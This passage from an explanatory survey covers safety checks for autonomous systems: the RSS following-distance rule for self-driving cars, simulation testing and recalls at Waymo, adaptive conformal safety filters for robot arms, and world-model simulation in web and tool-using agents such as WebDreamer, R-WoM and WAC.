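Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 s, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. Other assumptions give quite different results:

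| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| The response time is 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

If the distance becomes too short, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes. Its acceleration may not exceed a during the response time, and it must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. As with the quadrotor, the proof shows that each safe situation leads to another.

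The rule also works well alongside lookahead, because the planner can compare plans by any method while a separate check rejects those that break the rule. Since the rule applies to one other vehicle at a time, the car can calculate its own acceleration limit for each one and obey the strictest.

### Who chooses the numbers

An engineer can measure how hard the rear car brakes, but the car cannot measure how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in almost 3 m less, and a rear car that accelerates for a full second and then brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it at about 4.7 m/s. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² after that second, it stops with 17 m to spare. As with the quadrotor's tube, a small violation of one assumption therefore usually does no harm.

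Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that larger values for b_f make the guarantee more reliable but also make the car drive more timidly. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others. Longer following distances are safer but reduce traffic flow. If all cars are 5 m long and keep exactly the minimum distance, a lane carries about 1,170 cars per hour when that distance is 56.5 m and about 1,740 when it is 36.3 m. A company that could choose its own values would therefore have a commercial reason to assume strong brakes and quick responses.

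RSS allows a car to inconvenience others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a stricter rule under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. Allowing some inconvenience helps prevent the freezing robot problem, but a driver who fails to meet a duty can still cause a crash.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "safety" suggests. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a way to drive. He treats a proof for a complete automated driving system as a goal that needs further work. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies parts of RSS, analysing cars travelling in the same direction separately from cars approaching each other.

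A proof about the rule doesn't yet apply to the car itself, partly because of errors in perception. If the car ahead travels at 18 m/s but the sensors report 20, the safe distance is 61.3 m, almost 5 m more than the car keeps. The designer can add a margin for this, but needs a bound on the sensor error. The rule is also meant only to keep the car from being at fault in a collision. Passengers can be hurt just as badly in a collision that someone else causes, and we can't tell from compliance with RSS how often that will happen.

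### Testing in simulation before release

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported in February 2026 that it had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on public roads, and billions in simulation. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) introduces a learned simulator that generates what the car's cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) would record. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model trained on a very large collection of videos. By describing them, engineers can simulate events too rare to record in large numbers, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. They can also replay a real drive and test whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

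Waymo claims that the simulator is highly realistic and prepares its cars for rare events. The announcement gives example scenes but no figures on how closely simulated outcomes match those on the road. A simulated flood can look realistic even if the simulator gets the depth of the water or the slipperiness of the road wrong.

The case for simulation is strong because proving safety on the road takes so long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. To show with 95% confidence that they meet this target, the cars would have to drive about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. That is 450 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven, and in principle the company would have to start over after every change to the software.

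Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy perfectly. The developers then change the policy, and once in a hundred million hours the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not include that reaction, since it wasn't needed to predict the old policy's accident rate. The new policy could then exceed the target accident rate tenfold without causing any accidents in simulation.

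The academic benchmarks give little independent reassurance. Changing the traffic model in nuPlan-R was enough to reverse a ranking, and Look notes that UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions of HUGSIM. None of these studies compares simulated crash rates with real ones. For a direct test, a company would have to publish the rates it expects for particular events before a release, so that others could compare them with the actual rates afterwards.

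Incidents on the road provide less direct evidence. On 20 April 2026, two months after Waymo showed its simulated flood, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for standing water but not stop. Being able to simulate floods was not enough to prevent this failure, but that doesn't prove the simulator was wrong, since Waymo may never have simulated that situation.

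In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed lanes. Waymo also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Federal investigators are also examining whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. If Waymo tested the update in simulation first, the tests evidently did not predict how the cars would behave around real buses.

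## A robot arm whose learned simulator can be wrong

A robot arm can spill an open bag of sweets by pulling on it too quickly, or topple a vase by brushing against it. Such harm is hard to describe as a distance or with equations, but cameras can record it. Engineers therefore train a world model on camera images and use its predictions to decide when to override the robot. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies what happens when those predictions are wrong. Its method measures the world model's error while the robot works and widens the safety margin when the error grows.

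### From camera images to a safety value

The method builds on the latent safety filter introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025). An encoder network compresses each camera image into a *latent state*, a list of a few hundred numbers like MuZero's hidden state, and a second network predicts how each action changes it. Some of these world models also train a decoder to rebuild the camera image from the latent state, so people can see what the simulator predicts.

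A third network, the failure classifier, learns from images that people or programs have labelled as safe or failed. It gives each latent state z a margin l(z), which is negative if the sweets have spilled or the vase has fallen.

By then it is too late to act. The filter has to recognise states in which the vase is still standing but will fall whatever the arm does. It therefore uses a *safety value* V(z), the lowest margin that will occur from z onward if the robot follows the safest possible policy:

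V(z) = min{ l(z), max over *a* of V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that the simulator predicts after action *a*. Suppose the arm is near the vase and the margin is 2. If it pushes on, the vase tilts, which still has a margin of 1, but then falls whatever the arm does, which has a margin of −1. If it pulls back, the margin stays at 2. The tilting state has a safety value of min(1, −1) = −1, although nothing has broken yet. The state before it has a safety value of min(2, max(−1, 2)) = 2, because the arm can still pull back.

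Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its safety value. If the value is above a small threshold δ, the robot carries out its planned action. Otherwise, a *safety policy* takes over and picks the action with the highest safety value.

The world model has far too many latent states for a table like the one in ACAS X, so a neural network learns the safety value from rollouts in the model. In a simulated task with objects that could topple, the filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy that imitated demonstrations. But Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly computed value would only ensure that the robot chooses the actions that best avoid failure in its own representation of the world.

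### When the simulator predicts a harmless outcome

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how that representation can mislead. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a certain hazard. When they used the model to simulate the car driving into the hazard, it predicted that the car would teleport to a safe place. A safety value learned from such rollouts would mark the hazard as harmless, and the safety policy might even steer towards it, an example of model exploitation.

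The UNISafe filter trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. It treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure, just like a fallen vase, and then computes the safety value as before. It sets the disagreement threshold by applying conformal prediction to recorded runs, so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the recordings contain no examples of unfamiliar transitions.

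In one test, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The results over 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe (the filter of Nakamura and colleagues) | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

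The cruder measure also reacts to ordinary randomness, which no amount of data would remove. It prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

### Why ensembles can agree and still be wrong

Disagreement measures how far the predictions differ from each other, so it can be low even when all of them are far off. Cao and Bansal show this with a simulated car that must avoid obstacles. They trained its world model on 1,500 runs, then added a slippery region where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. Every member of the ensemble had learned the old speed, so their disagreement was no higher inside the region than outside, and it stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

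ACoFi, a filter introduced in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), failed in the same test for a related reason. It compares the safety value predicted for an action with an updated estimate one step later, and becomes more cautious if the first estimate was too high. But both estimates come from the same learned value function. In the slippery region, the second estimate was at least as high as the first for several steps, so ACoFi detected no error.

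Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors in long rollouts. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained world models of a widely used type on four simulated tasks, such as running and balancing a pole. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states, and compared the predicted body positions with those in the physics simulator after the same actions. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the predictions of an ensemble of five networks differed strongly at first. This disagreement soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing.

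Berger and colleagues suggest that the world model pulls its rollouts towards states that were common in training. The ensemble members agree about those states because they have plenty of data on them, but the real robot is in a different state. They call their evidence for this pull qualitative. The gap between the ensemble's disagreement and its error is better established, since they measured it over 500 rollouts in each setting. The same models also predicted more reward than the actions earned, perhaps because the robot was doing well in most of the common training states.

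Ensembles therefore seem better suited to checking the next step than a whole plan, though they can fail even at that. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that in a driving simulator, an ensemble's disagreement identified obstacles no better than chance, scoring 0.52 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

### Turning observed errors into a margin

Cao and Bansal use a comparison that the robot can make at every step. The world model has predicted a latent state, and the encoder then infers one from the new camera image. Their filter repeats this loop:

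1. It measures the distance between the predicted and the inferred latent state. This is the latest prediction error.
2. It adds the error to a list of past errors and calculates a radius from that list.
3. It predicts the next latent state for the action the robot has planned.
4. It searches all latent states within that radius of the prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. It allows the action if even this lowest value is above δ. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

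The radius has the same purpose as the quadrotor's fixed disturbance bound, but the filter recalculates it at every step. Like errors in MuZero's hidden states, the radius cannot be converted to centimetres.

To set the radius, the filter uses *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose behaviour changes over time. Ordinary conformal prediction uses a fixed rank in the list of past errors. The adaptive version moves to a higher rank after an error exceeds the radius, which counts as a miss, and to a lower one after an error stays within it. The update rule is

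αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target share of misses, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The working value αₜ starts at α. When it falls, the radius grows or stays the same.

Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and each error within the radius raises it by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Four errors within the radius offset one miss, so αₜ settles only if about a fifth of the errors are misses.

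Suppose the filter has recorded ten errors of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and αₜ is 0.2. With t errors on the list, the next radius is the error whose rank, counted from the smallest, is (t + 1)(1 − αₜ₊₁) rounded up. Here that is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the filter uses the ninth smallest error, 0.9. The robot then enters a situation that its simulator predicts badly for three steps:

| Step | Error | Radius | Miss? | New αₜ | Next radius |
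|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.5 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 1.4 | 1.6 | No | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 1.6 | No | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 1.5 | No | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The radius grows within one step and shrinks slowly. Suppose the predicted next state has a safety value of 0.4, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The lowest value within a radius of 0.9 is 0.22, so the robot may go ahead, but if the radius is 1.5, the lowest value is 0.10 and the safety policy takes over.

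A larger step size makes the radius respond faster but also fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 for daily stock prices. The value here is ten times larger because a robot about to knock over a vase has less time to adapt.

The radius also has an upper limit, because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing physically possible. For the simulated arm, the researchers recorded 100 calibration runs and calculated the 90th percentile of the step errors in each. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of these 100 values, which was 2.0. At the start of a task, when the filter has few error measurements, it uses this limit as its radius.

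The filter widens the radius only after a prediction has proved wrong, which is too late if the first wrong prediction leads the arm to topple the vase.

### What the guarantee limits

For adaptive conformal inference without an upper limit, Gibbs and Candès proved that over T steps the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ),

where α₁ is the starting value. With Cao and Bansal's settings this is 17/T. The result needs no assumption about how the errors arise, but it is an average over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee for that reason.

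Cao and Bansal's theorem accounts for the upper limit as well. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is at least a 95% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

of the steps. The 0.1 covers steps with errors above the upper limit. In a run of 100 steps, the bound allows misses in 47% of them, and even in a run of 1,000 steps it allows almost 32%.

The theorem assumes that the new run is *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. A slippery floor that was absent during calibration violates this assumption. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can also violate it by intervening, because the calibration runs may contain no recovery movements. If the errors then stay above the upper limit, every step can be a miss.

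None of this limits the probability of an accident. The misses might all happen while the arm is next to the vase. Even when the error stays within the radius, the safety value may be wrong, because the network learned it from rollouts in the same faulty simulator. In the slippery region, for example, the filter allows for an error in the car's next state but then evaluates that state as if the car would move at its normal speed afterward. The safety policy comes from the same rollouts and may also choose bad actions. Cao and Bansal call their method reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee.

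### Tests with a car, a vase and a tomato

In the slippery region, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The radius grew, the lowest safety value fell, and the safety policy steered the car away from the obstacle it had hit under the other filters. This is a single example and doesn't establish a failure rate.

The second test used a simulated arm that had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without toppling a vase. Its world model had learned from 3,000 runs, including 1,286 failures. LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far. The new filter intervened earlier. When the researchers decoded the worst latent state it had found, the image showed the vase toppling.

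Cao and Bansal first ran the task with only the world model's natural errors. Their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. They then created one kind of mismatch by changing the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, so that its predictions no longer matched the arm's timing. They created another by giving the model camera images up to four steps old.

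UNISafe had the fewest failures under these shifted conditions, but it left many tasks unfinished because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the safety policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. It also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the policy that normally controls the arm had not learned to resume after an interruption.

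Which of the two filters is better depends on how much harm a failure does. Cao and Bansal argue that a robot can finish a task later but can't undo breaking a vase. By that argument, UNISafe did better under shifted conditions than its success rate suggests, and it might be the right choice for an arm that works near people. But for most household tasks, a robot that regularly stalls would be of little use.

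In the third test, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a miss counted as a failure. The researchers replayed recorded commands under three conditions: ordinary throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and throws for which the world model received images ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second). For each condition, they used 20 recordings that had failed, to see how many a filter could turn into successes, and 20 that had succeeded, to see whether a filter would make them fail. They tested four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

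All four filters rescued many of the ordinary throws that would have failed. LatentSafe and ACoFi could do little about the sudden jerk, but UNISafe handled it well because the jerk was an unfamiliar action and the ensemble's predictions disagreed. With old images, the predictions mostly agreed, and the best of the three older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

These results are encouraging but uncertain, because each condition had only 20 recordings. If a filter rescues 10 of 20 throws, its true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. The replayed commands also continued regardless of what the filter did, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulated task. The delays and changed time steps produce the kind of error that the new filter measures. A hazard that causes no prediction error until the moment of harm, such as a crack in the vase, would be a harder test.

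Searching for the worst state also makes the new filter slower, at about 40 milliseconds per decision compared with about 18 for the others. The arm makes 15 decisions per second, which allows 67 milliseconds for each.

### Whether more data would solve the problem

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic about warning signals from inside the simulator. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of prediction error, all of which they attribute to gaps in the training data. The model sometimes redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one, ignored the action, or predicted an impossible event, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

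They also developed three signals that need no extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the state has moved. The second measures how much the prediction still changes in the later stages of its calculation. The third compares predictions that start from different random noise. On about 9,000 sequences that the model had not seen, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the actual prediction error. Some of this correlation may reflect differences between tasks, because the sequences came from all 200 tasks.

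Hansen and Wang then used the first signal to decide which data to collect for ten new tasks. The robot simulated several action sequences and carried out the one with the highest signal. Fifty of these runs per task raised the planner's average score from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifty runs by an expert policy or a human player raised it to 0.362, and fifty runs of random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

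Their test sequences came from the same tasks, with the same physics, as the training data. Under those conditions, a simulator is most likely to be wrong where it had little training data, and its own signals can reveal this. The slippery region is different because the car's position and speed command are familiar but the floor has changed. Data from the region would correct the simulator, as Hansen and Wang would expect, but until someone has driven there, a signal calculated without observing the outcome can't show that the data are needed.

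A robot could use internal warning signals to stay out of unfamiliar situations, and the observed error to become more careful when a familiar situation behaves differently. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings apply to much larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors.

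## Web agents that predict the result of a click before making it

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a browser. It reads a page, then clicks, types or scrolls to carry out a task such as booking a train ticket. Like the robot arm near the vase, it can do irreversible damage, such as buying the wrong ticket, sending a half-finished email or deleting a customer's record. Engineers can let a robot arm topple vases in a laboratory to collect training data, but a web agent that practises on a real shopping site places real orders.

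### Why going back does not work

In 2024, Jing Yu Koh and colleagues built a *tree search* agent that explores a website by clicking a link, judging the result, then going back to try another. It records the actions that led to each page, and returns to a page by resetting the website and repeating them. This works on VisualWebArena, a benchmark made up of private copies of a shop, a forum and a site for classified advertisements.

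In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent cannot reset a real website to an earlier state, and that Amazon alone offers many actions that change something, from submitting an order to changing privacy settings. A shop may allow cancellations, but an agent that tries actions on the live site to see what they do would have to know that before it placed the order.

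*Reactive* agents take whatever action looks best on the current page, without searching. This keeps the number of clicks low but doesn't make any click safer. Gu and colleagues instead let the agent search in a simulator. They use a language model as the simulator because no one has written down the rules of every website, and the model has learned from a vast number of web pages what buttons usually do.

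### How WebDreamer chooses an action

Their agent, WebDreamer, repeats the planning loop from the first section, with descriptions in words as its predicted states:

1. It proposes actions. A language model looks at a screenshot of the page and suggests several, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box.
2. It filters them. A second prompt removes actions that are unlikely to help.
3. It simulates each remaining action. A language model describes what would change on the page, without generating the page itself.
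4. It imagines further steps if the horizon is longer than one. The model proposes an action on the page it has just described, predicts the result, and so on.
5. It scores each rollout. A language model judges whether the rollout completes the task (1), is on the right track (0.5) or is wrong (0). WebDreamer averages the scores from several rollouts and judgements.
6. It carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that follows and starts again.

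In one example, a user wants to buy a disk, and WebDreamer compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. It clicks "Electronics", which has a score of 0.8. Three judgements of 1 and two of 0.5 would give that average.

### What the simulation gained and cost

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 tasks from VisualWebArena and on two benchmarks that use live websites. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed:

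| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B before training | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, so the comparisons between methods are now more useful than the success rates. On the private copies, tree search completed six or seven more tasks than WebDreamer but took much longer. A shopping task took tree search an average of 786 seconds, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the reactive agent. Tree search also took 11.4 real actions per task, while the other two took 4.5.

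Simulating clicks helps only if the simulator is good enough. Dreamer-7B is a small model that Gu and colleagues trained on 3.1 million recorded interactions with web pages. Without this training, WebDreamer using the same model did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks. A program that mostly clicked at random produced the recordings. It presumably completed few purchases, so the training data probably contain little about the actions that matter most for safety.

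To check that simulation caused the gain, the researchers removed it and had the judge score the proposed actions directly. This version did only a little better than the reactive agent.

WebDreamer beat the reactive agent when looking one, two or three steps ahead, but did best with one. Gu and colleagues found that the decline came partly from the usual build-up of prediction errors and partly from how the model imagined its next action. It often chose one that suited the task but was not available on the page it had predicted. This made every rollout seem to go fairly well, so the judge could hardly tell them apart.

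They also tested the simulators separately, in 141 situations where they knew a correct action, drawn from 44 tasks. With GPT-4o, the correct action scored at least as high as every wrong one in 81% of situations. It did so in every situation of a task for only 52% of tasks. This is about what independent errors would produce, since a task had 3.2 situations on average and 0.81^3.2 is 0.51. Ties counted as correct, so the agent's actual rate of correct choices may be lower.

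### Predicting changes and looking things up

Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues developed a similar agent at about the same time, in *Web Agents with World Models*. They trained its simulator on a small amount of data from the websites the agent would use, and had the simulator describe in words only what an action changes. As with Atari screens, a simulator that had to reproduce the whole page might miss an important detail, such as the line confirming an order.

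Chae and colleagues tested whether a model could pick the true next page from two candidates. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, repeated this test with newer models and added a longer one, in which the model had to write a plan for a whole task. A language model then judged whether the plan agreed with official documentation:

| Model | Picks the true next page | Whole plan agrees with documentation | The same, after reading documentation |
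|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 65% | 95% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict the next step fairly well but are unreliable over a whole procedure. Comparing the two tests can't show how quickly errors grow, because guessing would score 50% on the first and probably close to 0% on the second. The second test also used only 40 tasks, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look because the models had read the kind of document that the judge used to mark them.

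Better evidence comes from their agent, R-WoM, which looks up documentation before it simulates:

- It rewrites the task as a search query, retrieves passages from manuals and tutorials, and has a language model rank them by relevance.
- Its simulator reads the best passages and writes out several future steps in one go.
- The judge ranks the resulting rollouts against each other, because separate scores often fail to distinguish plans that all look plausible.

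When Mei and colleagues varied the horizon from one to four steps, WebDreamer's success rate fell beyond two steps, while R-WoM's rose until three and then fell. The documentation R-WoM uses therefore made a slightly longer horizon useful.

They also ran the agents with newer models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. For tasks that no manual covered, R-WoM used tutorials that a language model had written from recordings of other tasks. The table gives success rates:

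| Agent | Manual available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Manual available, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No manual, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No manual, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 29.4% | 59.1% | 32.3% | 45.8% |
| Plain agent with documentation | 27.8% | 60.4% | 33.4% | 46.1% |
| WebDreamer | 31.2% | 62.1% | 30.9% | 46.4% |
| R-WoM | 39.1% | 67.8% | 35.7% | 49.3% |

On tasks with a manual, switching to the newer model raised the plain agent's success rate by almost 30 percentage points, and R-WoM added about nine more. WebDreamer's advantage over the plain agent was small at best, and it disappeared with the older model on tasks without manuals. Simulation still helped the newer model, but most of the benefit depended on documentation to correct the predictions.

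Simulating actions also takes a lot of computation. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebDreamer processed seven times as much input text as the plain agent, and R-WoM 2.3 times as much. Mei and colleagues reduced this to about 1.1 times by usually simulating only when the agent is stuck or an earlier action has failed, and only if its candidate actions really differ. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this avoided 84% of the simulations and lowered the success rate only from 67.8% to 66.4%.

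This saving makes sense for completing tasks, but it would be a poor rule for preventing harm, because an agent that confidently proposes one wrong purchase would make it without simulating anything. To prevent this, a designer would make simulation depend on whether an action can be undone. All the agents in this section follow fixed rules about when to simulate, whereas *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines agents that decide this for themselves.

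### Exploring first and building a map

*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the imagined outcomes with recorded ones. Before the agent receives a task, several simpler agents explore the website and record, for each action, the pages before and after it and a short summary of what changed. A separate memory stores the site's hazards and its rules, such as the date format it accepts. During a task, the agent looks up the recorded result of each candidate action instead of having a language model predict it. For an untried action, the lookup returns only a general placeholder.

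The agent, originally called ATLAS, then combines these results into rollouts several steps long. It multiplies each rollout's value by 1 − U for every step, where U is the uncertainty of that step. For example, a three-step rollout with a value of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 at each step has an adjusted value of 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.66. A one-step rollout with a value of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has an adjusted value of 0.67, so the agent would choose the shorter one.

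WebATLAS completed 63% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, another benchmark with copied websites, compared with 53.9% for the best earlier agent. Cheng and colleagues did not have to train a model for each website.

The discount for uncertainty favors familiar plans but does not limit harm, because the agent still picks the plan with the highest adjusted value even if every plan is uncertain. The map also has gaps where a safety check most depends on it. Cheng and colleagues note that lookahead in the map carries out no irreversible actions, but building the map requires real actions. Explorers can press "Place order" on a copy of a shop and record the result, but on a real shop they would have to buy something or leave that result out of the map.

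### Simulating calls to tools

Many agents now work without a browser and call external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to services such as maps or databases. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tested simulation on 24 tasks that combine tools from two or three services. Their simulating agents use a language model to predict what each tool would return, plan a whole sequence of calls, and then carry out the plan. The plain agent makes one or more real calls, reads the results and decides what to do next.

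The table compares the plain agent with the simulating agent that had the highest overall score for each planning model. The scores, from 0 to 100, come from a language model and automatic checks:

| Planning model | Agent | Task fulfilment | Tool selection | Overall score | Real calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Plain | 46.8 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Simulating | 32.8 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 2.4 |
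| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 66.6 | 58.2 | 56.6 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Simulating | 41.8 | 65.3 | 52.1 | 7.1 |

The simulating agents chose better tools but fulfilled less of the task. With the stronger model, the plain agent also had the higher overall score. Ganapavarapu and Patel then added a measure that rewards successful calls and penalises the number of calls, and with it the simulating agent scored higher, 61.5 to 52.9.

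The simulating agents did not revise their plans after seeing real results, because the researchers left out that step to save money. The robot-arm experiments in the first section suggest that this alone can lower the success rate considerably, so the comparison doesn't show that simulation makes an agent worse at its task. A fairer test would let both kinds of agent replan.

Whether fewer calls are worth a less complete result depends on what the calls do. Thirty searches in a database of scientific papers do no harm, so the plain agent's trial and error works well there. If the calls delete files or transfer money, even one failed attempt can do unacceptable harm. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that write or destroy data to future work, so their tests omit the actions for which simulation would be most valuable.

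### Can an agent reject its own action?

So far, the agents have used simulation mainly to choose between candidate actions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a second use, in which the simulator helps to screen or rewrite an action that the agent has already proposed. WebDreamer always carries out its best candidate, even if the judge considers all of them wrong. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, try to prevent this with an agent called WAC:

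1. A language model proposes actions. If the situation seems difficult, the model that serves as the simulator first gives advice.
2. The simulator describes the page that would follow each action.
3. A judge, also a language model, gives each predicted outcome a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
4. If the best score is at least 0.4, WAC carries out that action.
5. Otherwise, it returns the judge's explanations to the first model, which proposes new actions, and the check starts again.

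WAC stops after three rounds of revision. If no action has scored at least 0.4 by then, it carries out the highest-scoring one anyway. It has no fallback, whereas a self-driving car's safety filter can brake and the robot arm's can hand over to a safety policy. An obvious fallback would be to stop and ask the user.

The gains were small. With the same language model for all agents, WAC completed 24.5% of VisualWebArena tasks, while WebDreamer and a reactive agent each completed 22.7%. On the 300 live tasks of Online-Mind2Web, WAC completed 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7% and the reactive agent 12.7%. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is about four tasks on each benchmark. In a separate test on 56 tasks, adding the revision step to WebDreamer raised the number completed from 18 to 19. Shen and colleagues also found improvements of one or two tasks with two other language models, so the evidence is consistent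 but still weak.

In these results, a task that fails because the agent clicked the wrong menu counts the same as one that fails because it bought the wrong product. Shen and colleagues present WAC as risk-aware, but they don't report how often it prevented a harmful action. They do describe one task in which it rejected a bad first step and then succeeded.

### Whether WAC's score measures risk

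A probability is *calibrated* if it matches how often the event happens. For example, about 10% of the actions to which an agent assigns a 10% risk of harm should do harm. In WAC, a score of 0.5 means that an action seems to be on the right track, and the threshold of 0.4 separates such actions from "wrong" ones. The score is not a calibrated probability or a bound, so 0.5 doesn't mean that the action fails half the time. Shen and colleagues report no comparison of the scores with actual outcomes.

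The score measures progress, which can differ from safety. An action that books the right flight but also adds travel insurance completes the task, so the judge could give it a 1. The delivery robot's rule similarly permitted the detour past the glass cabinet.

WAC collects three judgements of each outcome, which should make the score less erratic but would not solve this problem. In the main tests, the same language model proposes the action, predicts the result and judges it. If it misreads a date on the screenshot, all three steps may rely on the wrong date.

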